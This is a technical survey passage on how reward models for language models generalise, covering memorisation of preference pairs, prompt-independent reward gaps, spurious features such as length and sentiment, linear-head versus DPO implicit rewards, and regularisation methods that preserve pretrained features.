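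Benchmarks can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. In the part that tests for on-topic answers, nine of the ten strongest features involved length and formatting rather than particular words, so a reward model could do well there partly by relying on shortcuts. In the part that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was statistically significant.

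### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit a training pair without learning anything that applies to other pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how often this happens, using a quantity called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. Counterfactual memorisation is the average of $p$ over models that trained on the pair, minus its average over models that did not:

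$$\mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

A pair that averages 0.95 when the reward model trains on it and 0.90 when it doesn't scores 0.05, because the model could predict the choice from other comparisons. A pair with averages of 0.90 and 0.20 scores 0.70, because other comparisons pointed to the wrong answer and the model got it right only after training on that pair.

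Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each person's comparisons together so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from some comparisons when others were held out. The reward models started from a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

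The two datasets differ in ways that matter for the findings. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 1 to 100. The responses in the first turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, who picked the best of four responses by a single language model.

Most pairs had high averages whether or not they were in the training data, so strong memorisation was rare. To find out where it occurred, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled the responses for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added information about the users and conversations. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's scores from these features, then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it.

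Reward models performed better on training pairs when people strongly preferred one response, but preference strength was much less useful for predicting performance on held-out pairs. The models therefore memorised many pairs in which people had a clear favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model should instead predict the clear cases from general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. They suggest that widening the reward gap on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the training loss, but they did not test this. For PRISM, the loss also included the strength of each preference, which may have contributed to the result. Community Alignment showed the same pattern without that term, although its preference strengths had to be estimated from how different people answered the same prompt.

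Reward models also relied on details of how the dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models never received this information, but they could infer it from style, and they gave higher scores to responses from language models that people generally preferred. When someone chose a response from an unpopular language model, the reward models did somewhat worse on that pair if it was in the training data and much worse if it was held out. This shortcut doesn't help them score responses from a new language model whose style wasn't in the comparisons.

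All the responses in Community Alignment came from one language model, so a reward model could not rely on which model wrote a response. Performance still fell sharply on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or topics, and attribute the drop to reward models memorising a quirk in data collection. The drop could also have occurred because this group had different preferences, which a reward model could learn only from their comparisons.

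The third finding is that reward models used length as a shortcut here too. Length and complexity contributed about twice as much to predictions of held-out performance as to predictions of performance on training pairs. Reward models did well on unseen pairs when the chosen response was longer, but had to memorise the pairs in which it was shorter. They treated compliance similarly, and memorised many of the pairs in which people preferred a refusal. In a separate analysis of hidden representations, the most strongly memorised PRISM pairs often had very brief chosen responses, some only one word long. The evidence on refusals comes mainly from PRISM, because Community Alignment contains very few.

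In the two-feature example, the pairs with a short, good response are the ones that could correct the weight on length. A large model can instead memorise these exceptions and keep its general preference for length. Its training accuracy improves, but it will still overrate new responses that are long and bad.

These results may overstate how much an ordinary reward model memorises. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data in order to study memorisation, but held-out accuracy was best after one. With further training, it fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The individual scores are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, and the analysis is correlational, so it does not establish causes.

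### Judging a response without its prompt

Several experiments in the previous section suggested that reward models depend too little on the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Bradley–Terry training allows this. A given pair of responses usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower the loss by learning which response is better in general. Nothing in the data shows that the other response would be better under a different prompt.

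Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)$$

The prompt-free gap shows which response the reward model would favour if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds. To make the split unique, they choose the prompt-free gap so that, once it is subtracted, the reward model favours neither response on average:

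$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1,y_2}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is over prompts that could have led to these two responses. In practice, Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset and weight them by how likely each is to produce the responses. The left side always falls as the prompt-free gap rises, so a simple search finds the solution.

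Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the reward gap is 3 under one and −1 under the other. The prompt-free gap is 1, the average of the two, and the prompt-related gaps are 2 and −2. With more prompts, the prompt-free gap can differ from the average, because a very large gap affects it little more than a moderately large one. For example, gaps of 0, 0 and 9 average 3, but their prompt-free gap is about 1.1.

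Mao and colleagues tested how much the prompt affects the gap in reward between two responses. They took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and two datasets it had trained on, and replaced each prompt with others chosen at random from the same dataset. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values, so most of each gap came from the responses alone.

This isn't always a mistake. If a random prompt makes both responses irrelevant, there may be no correct preference between them, and a clear, grammatical response may still deserve the higher score. The prompt-free part of the reward can contain useful judgements of general quality as well as shortcuts.

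In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, selected so that the chosen response was longer 80% of the time. The prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of longer responses, even in pairs where people had chosen the shorter one, while the prompt-related gap grew much more slowly. The model did poorly on RewardBench, with an average accuracy of 50.6% and only 29.8% on the harder chat questions, well below chance. Giving priority to pairs with small prompt-free gaps during training raised the average to 55.8%, but raised accuracy on harder chat only to 31.1%.

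Mao and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset, which a reward model could fit only by using the prompt. For half of the original pairs, they added a copy with the opposite label and an extra instruction that made this label correct. If people had chosen the longer response, for example, the copy asked for a response as short as possible. Ordinary training on this version produced a strong preference, regardless of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected. Average accuracy fell to 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone.

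The split assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts, which may not be true of every reward model. Mao and colleagues therefore use the split to select training pairs and do not treat the prompt-related part as a corrected score.

### Target and spoiler features

Whether the reward should depend on a feature is determined by what the developer wants as well as by the feature's relation to the prompt. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) distinguish target features, which the developer intends the reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it learns by accident. They studied Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and treated those two qualities as the targets. The 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment.

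GPT-4 Turbo marked each feature as present or absent in every text. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the rewards:

$$r_i = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the change in reward associated with feature $\tau$ when the other features stay the same.

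Training an OpenAssistant reward model on this dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward therefore moved towards harmlessness, a target feature, but eloquence, a spoiler feature, still had a substantial effect.

The later reward model still misranked 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them, while the earlier one misranked 43%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The models may have been right more often than the annotators in these cases, or they may share a bias. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response, so other features could influence what the reward model learns from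 those pairs.

Feature imprints are hard to estimate when features nearly always occur together. Revel and colleagues drop any feature whose variance inflation factor, a measure of how well the other features predict it, is above 5. In the two-feature example, quality and length would each have a factor of 10.3, and before rounding these sum to the trace of 20.5 for independent test pairs. The features whose imprints are hardest to estimate are therefore the ones a reward model is most likely to confuse.

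Changing the texts directly avoids some of this difficulty. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and considered only texts whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

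## Why a linear head and a log-probability reward generalise differently

When several rewards fit the comparisons equally well, the reward model's structure helps determine which one it learns. The cleanest way to study this is to change only the reward formula and keep the comparisons, loss and language model the same. Researchers have done this for two common formulas, a linear head and a log-probability ratio. The linear head is usually more accurate on reworded responses, but neither formula is better under every kind of shift.

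### The two formulas

An explicit reward model has the usual linear head, so its reward is $r_{\text{ex}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$.

An implicit reward model has no head. Its reward is a scaled log-probability ratio between two language models:

$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a language model after training on the comparisons, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before that training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as probable, its reward is 0.3.

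The log-probability reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty and solves it for the reward. The result is the log-probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in Bradley–Terry training, which compares responses to the same prompt. A DPO policy can therefore also serve as a reward model.

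A language model computes the probability of a response one token at a time. It has an unembedding matrix $U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the current hidden representation determines how probable that token is as the next one. The implicit reward is therefore a sum over tokens:

$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

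where $y_k$ is the $k$th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. The explicit reward depends on the tokens only through the representation of the whole text, while the implicit reward also depends directly on which tokens the response contains.

In theory, the choice between a linear head and a log-probability reward need not matter. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that DPO produces the same policy as training an explicit reward model and then optimising a policy against it, assuming exact optimisation and that both kinds of model can represent the same set of rewards. Under these assumptions, a difference in practice would have to come from what each model learns from limited data.

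### Accuracy on other datasets

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) provided the first controlled evidence of a difference. They trained both kinds of reward model from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

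The explicit and implicit models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, averaging 76.6% and 76.7%, but on the other datasets the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report that across five out-of-distribution settings the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The explicit model did better in more than 90% of the out-of-distribution experiments, sometimes even when the implicit model was more accurate in distribution. With Gemma-7B and Anthropic's comparisons, for example, the implicit model was more accurate in distribution (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%).

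The datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each shift separately. To test a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To test a response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had versions of Llama 3 write new responses. The explicit model was more accurate in both cases.

The difference also affected policies trained with the reward models. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label a policy's new responses, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's.

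The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the two kinds of model. The explicit models trained for one pass through the data, and the implicit ones for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. Among the exceptions to the overall result, a small implicit model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena did about one point better than the explicit one on two other chat datasets, and scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with the explicit model's 62.0%.

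*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap out of distribution. The two kinds of model again had similar average accuracy in distribution, but on RewardBench the averages for three language models were between 71% and 79% with a linear head and between 42% and 53% with the DPO reward. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup. A hybrid that kept the linear head for scoring and added the DPO loss during training averaged between 78% and 82%, so the log-probability ratio can be a useful training signal even when it is a poor reward.

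A more recent test by Zhou and Li also favoured an explicit reward model over an implicit one. They tested whether reward models adjust to the style a prompt requests. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO was right on 55.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an explicit model of similar size, was right on 61.9%. The two models were trained on different data, so the difference in their reward formulas may not explain the gap.

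### What one training step does to an unseen response

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how training on one comparison changes the reward of another response. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the head $u$ in the explicit model and only the matrix $U$ in the implicit one.

Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $g$ one minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. A training step on the comparison $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the explicit model's head from $u$ to

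$$u + \eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$$

Taking the inner product with the representation of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ gives the change in its reward:

$$\Delta r_{\text{ex}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

An unseen response's reward rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the chosen response will usually gain reward too, even if it shares no words with the original.

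For the implicit model, the same calculation compares every token of the unseen response with every token of the two training responses. For small learning rates,

$$\Delta r_{\text{im}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \big[S(y^+) - S(y^-)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(v)\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\ h_{x,v_{<l}} \rangle$$

The inner products again measure the similarity of hidden representations, but each now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Write $p_k$ for the model's next-token probabilities just before the unseen token $\bar y_k$, and $q_l$ for those just before the training token $v_l$. The coefficient is

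$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - q_l(\bar y_k) - p_k(v_l) + \langle p_k, q_l \rangle$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. Synonyms often meet this condition, so the coefficient can reverse the effect of similar meaning.

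For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are the single tokens "yes", "sure", "no" and "never". The annotator prefers "yes" to "no". The net effect of one training step on each answer, in units of $\eta g \beta^2$ times the squared length of the prompt's representation, is the coefficient with "yes" minus the coefficient with "no":

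| Answer | Probability before the step | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The reward for "sure" falls even though it means the same as "yes". Probabilities must sum to one, and this step adds more probability to "yes" than it removes from "no", so the other answers must lose some. "Sure" and "never" lose exactly the same amount of reward, so the implicit model has learned nothing about which is better. An explicit model would raise the reward for "sure" relative to "never" if its representations of them resembled those of "yes" and "no" respectively.

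### A theorem and a small test

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. It assumes that

- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is a single token;
- both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly;
- gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the language model before training.

The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training. Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training. This is because the rows of $U$ for unseen tokens never change, and the normalising term in the probabilities cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the two rewards in every test pair stay equal.

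The explicit model's result depends on the hidden representations. Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector that separates every training pair by at least 1:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. The theorem therefore shows that a linear head can use well-organised representations in a case where the implicit reward cannot. It does not guarantee that a linear head generalises well, because $u^*$ could rank all of the test pairs correctly or none of them.

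The failure concerns new responses more than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, an implicit model can generalise well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

To test the idea on longer responses, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained the reward models on 80 prompts to prefer agreement. At test time, the preferred responses were "My response would be certainly" or "My response would be absolutely", and the dispreferred ones were "I lean toward not really" or "I lean toward nope".

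| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

These are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Training updated all the parameters, so the result doesn't depend on fixed representations. The vector $u^*$, calculated from the original language models, ranked 97% to 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. The theorem requires $u^*$ to rank these pairs correctly for the explicit model to succeed.

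The implicit models did much worse than the 50% accuracy the theorem would suggest, and the wording of the test may explain why. Both of the preferred paraphrases begin with "My", and so do two of the four responses that the models were trained to reject. An implicit model that has made "My" less probable as a first word will penalise the correct answer. With only two paraphrases on each side, one such overlap can reverse the ranking of almost every pair. The test is strong evidence that implicit models depend on particular words, but the 2% accuracy is probably not typical of paraphrases in general.

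### Results on chat, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics comparisons from a dataset called RewardMATH. Both kinds fitted more than 99% of their training pairs. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs:

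| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
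| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate under every token-level shift, but in chat they already led by more than 10 points on unaltered responses. The two kinds of model lost almost the same accuracy under paraphrasing (6.5 and 6.7 points), and the explicit models lost more under translation. Bad paraphrases probably explain little of the loss, since a manual check found only one in 40. The chat results therefore show that explicit models judge reworded responses more accurately, but not that they lose less accuracy when the wording changes.

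Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on unaltered chat to the same cause, because new responses to new prompts always differ in wording from the training responses. This could also explain why Lin and colleagues, who trained on far more data, found no such gap. Fewer words will be unfamiliar to a model trained on 100,000 comparisons than to one trained on 2,000. Neither group tested this explanation.

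The clearest difference under a token-level shift is in mathematics, where the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. But Wu and colleagues found that part of reward models' accuracy on these problems comes from the format of the answers, and format may also explain part of the explicit models' near-perfect score.

When the task changed, the implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones in most cases. They did better on code after either kind of training, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat. This advantage is unexplained and may not be reliable. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, and the explicit model scored 83.0% to the implicit model's 71.7%.

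Like higher accuracy, larger gaps between rewards tend to help reinforcement learning, because a policy has little to learn from when all its responses receive similar rewards. Razin and colleagues measured the average gap between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards. On new chat pairs, it was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones.

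Two other differences between the formulas might have caused these results. The implicit reward uses the hidden representations of partial responses, which may be misleading, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on chat. They gave the explicit model the average of the representations at every token and removed the reference term from the implicit reward. The overall pattern stayed the same.

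A third kind of reward model uses the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. It scored 66.6% on average under the token-level shifts in chat, nearly the same as the linear head, and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always "Yes". The weakness of the implicit reward therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, not from using probabilities.

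### Is generation the harder task?

An older explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to generate good responses as well as rank them, because raising a response's reward also makes the language model more likely to write it. In many tasks, finding a correct answer is harder than checking one, so having to learn to generate might make an implicit model rank responses badly.

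Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones perfectly and still almost never generate a correct one. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, the implicit reward of every correct response is exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model generates a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new model generates one at most once in about 45 million.

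They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. The prompts described networks of 10 points, and each comparison paired a valid route with an invalid one. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. When asked to write a route itself, the implicit model produced no valid route for any network in the training or test set. An implicit reward model can therefore learn to verify without learning to generate, but this was one artificial task, and the difficulty of generation may still matter elsewhere.

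Swamy and colleagues reach a different conclusion from experiments on summarising Reddit posts. They compared three reward models built on the same language model:

- a global model, which has a linear head and scores the whole summary;
- a local model, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens without a reference model;
- a DPO model, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities.

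The global model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the local model and then the DPO model. When each reward model chose the best of $n$ summaries, the order was the same for large $n$. Most of this agrees with Razin and colleagues, but here subtracting the reference made the reward model worse.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a local reward is a more complicated thing to learn. For a policy that is optimal for a global reward $r$, apart from a term shared by all the candidate tokens, the log-probability of the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ is

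$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every possible way of finishing the response. A local model has to fit this sum at every token, whereas a global model only has to judge the finished text. In a supporting experiment, a global reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

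They also tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. Normally, a DPO policy improved when it was trained on new summaries labelled by the global model, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. The improvement nearly disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which made them easy to write. It disappeared completely when the true reward was the word overlap with a human-written reference summary, which makes judging about as hard as writing.

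These two tests measured policy quality, not reward model accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may help explain why DPO produces worse policies, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately.

The two explanations predict different results for very short responses. If the gap in accuracy comes from the difficulty of generation, it should shrink as responses get shorter. But if it comes from dependence on particular tokens, it should remain whenever the test responses use new words, as it does in the theorem about single tokens. The Persona test supports the second explanation, because its responses were only about five words long and the gap was almost as large as possible.

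## Keeping the language model's pretrained features during training

The previous section's theorem about linear heads assumes fixed hidden representations, but ordinary training changes them along with the head. If pretraining produced features that work for many kinds of text, fitting a few thousand comparisons could damage them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training only the head, preserving the model's ability to generate text, or penalising changes to the representations.

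### Feature distortion

The idea that training can damage good features in this way comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied image classifiers, but the mechanism could affect any pretrained network (the backbone) that gets a new head.

Suppose responses have two properties, $a$ and $b$, which the backbone combines into one feature, $h = 0.6a + 0.8b$. The true reward is $2h$, or $1.2a + 1.6b$. In the training data, $b$ is always 0. If the backbone stays frozen, the head has to learn a weight of 2 to fit the data, so the predicted reward is correct for every value of $b$.

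Now train the head and the backbone together, starting from a head weight of 0. Training changes the head weight $v$ and the feature's coefficient $c$ on $a$, but it never changes the 0.8, because $b$ is 0 in every example. With squared error and very small steps, $v^2 - c^2$ stays at its starting value of −0.36. Training stops when $vc = 1.2$, which happens at $v = 1.02$ and $c = 1.18$. The learned reward is

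$$1.02\,(1.18a + 0.8b) = 1.2a + 0.81b$$

The learned reward fits the training data perfectly but gives $b$ only half the weight it should. If one response is better than another by 1 in $a$ and worse by 1 in $b$, its true reward is 0.4 lower, but its learned reward is 0.39 higher.

The error arises because the head and the features change together, and the features change only in the directions that the training data cover. If the head weight had started at 2, neither the head nor the features would have changed. Large early steps are not the cause, since the calculation assumes infinitely small ones.

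Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with squared error. If the pretrained features are perfect, training only the head gives no error on new data, while training the whole network from a random head gives some error at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. If the features are imperfect, training the whole network fits the original distribution better, because the backbone can adapt to it.

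Experiments on ten distribution shifts in image classification compared three ways of training a pretrained network. Training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1% in distribution and 59.3% out of distribution. Training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network did best, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Training only the head did worse than training the whole network when the out-of-distribution images closely resembled the training images, and also when the pretrained features were poor. On one animal dataset with a weaker pretrained network, it scored 66% out of distribution, against 71% for training the whole network.

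The measured feature changes support the theory less clearly. On that animal dataset, ordinary training moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in a real network the features of unfamiliar inputs move almost as much.

### Freezing the backbone

Training only the head leaves the pretrained features undistorted and takes little compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) proposes small reward models that take a language model's stored representations as input, and reports that they typically train in one to five minutes without a GPU. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that a linear head on frozen features is enough for strong reward modelling with images and captions, although higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always improve best-of-n selection.

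However, a frozen backbone cannot learn features that the comparisons require but pretraining did not supply. Features learned from next-token prediction may represent a response's topic and style very well without making its quality easy to read out with a small head.

### Keeping the text-generation head

The generalizable reward model (GRM) is a compromise from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. It trains the backbone but keeps the language model's original output head beside the new reward head. Both heads read the same hidden representations, and training minimises a combined loss:

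$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how well the text-generation head still works. In the version that Yang and colleagues prefer, the second loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons. Here $\pi(y^+ \mid x)$ is the probability that the text-generation head gives to the chosen response. The default values are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the second loss is about 6.9, so it adds 0.07 to the total. The reward loss starts at about 0.69, so the constraint is fairly light.

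GRM lets the representations change freely as long as the text-generation head, which also trains, can still predict the chosen responses from them. This keeps the features useful for predicting text, at least on the text in the comparisons, and needs no extra data.

Yang and colleagues derive the second loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy. They minimise the reward loss plus a multiple of the highest penalised reward that any policy could obtain. By the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$, that highest value is the average of

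$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is the same for every response to a given prompt. It can therefore be averaged over the chosen responses alone. If their average reward is fixed at zero, only the logarithms remain, and minimising the expression makes the chosen responses more probable under $\pi^*$. In the derivation, however, the reward determines $\pi^*$ exactly. GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with a separate head that is linked to the reward only through shared representations, so the derivation motivates the loss without guaranteeing that it works.

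### Results with little and much data

Yang and colleagues trained the three kinds of reward model on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, starting from a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. They used two outside tests: HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a set of human preferences about answers to MT-Bench questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

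| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
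| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training scored 3.9 points higher than freezing the language model on in-distribution data, but 3.7 points lower on HHH Alignment. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of feature distortion. However, the two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, so freezing helped on only one of the two out-of-distribution tests, and the results are reported without margins of error.

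With 40,000 pairs, ordinary training did better than the frozen model on all three tests, and its lead grew with 400,000. Yang and colleagues explain that a model with more trainable parameters can make better use of a large dataset. The frozen model gained only 1.6 points in distribution from 50 times as much data, so its fixed features were limiting its performance.

GRM was best in every row group. With 40,000 pairs, it was more accurate on both out-of-distribution tests than ordinary training with 400,000. Its in-distribution advantage was largest with 8,000 pairs, at 2.9 points. Feature distortion does not explain this in-distribution advantage, because a model with distorted features should still do well on familiar data. The generation loss may also prevent ordinary overfitting.

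The comparison is less extreme than it looks, because the "ordinary training" used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. Yang and colleagues also did not try training the head first and then everything else, the remedy that worked best for images. That would have tested distortion more directly, because it would have removed the effect of a random head without adding a generation loss.

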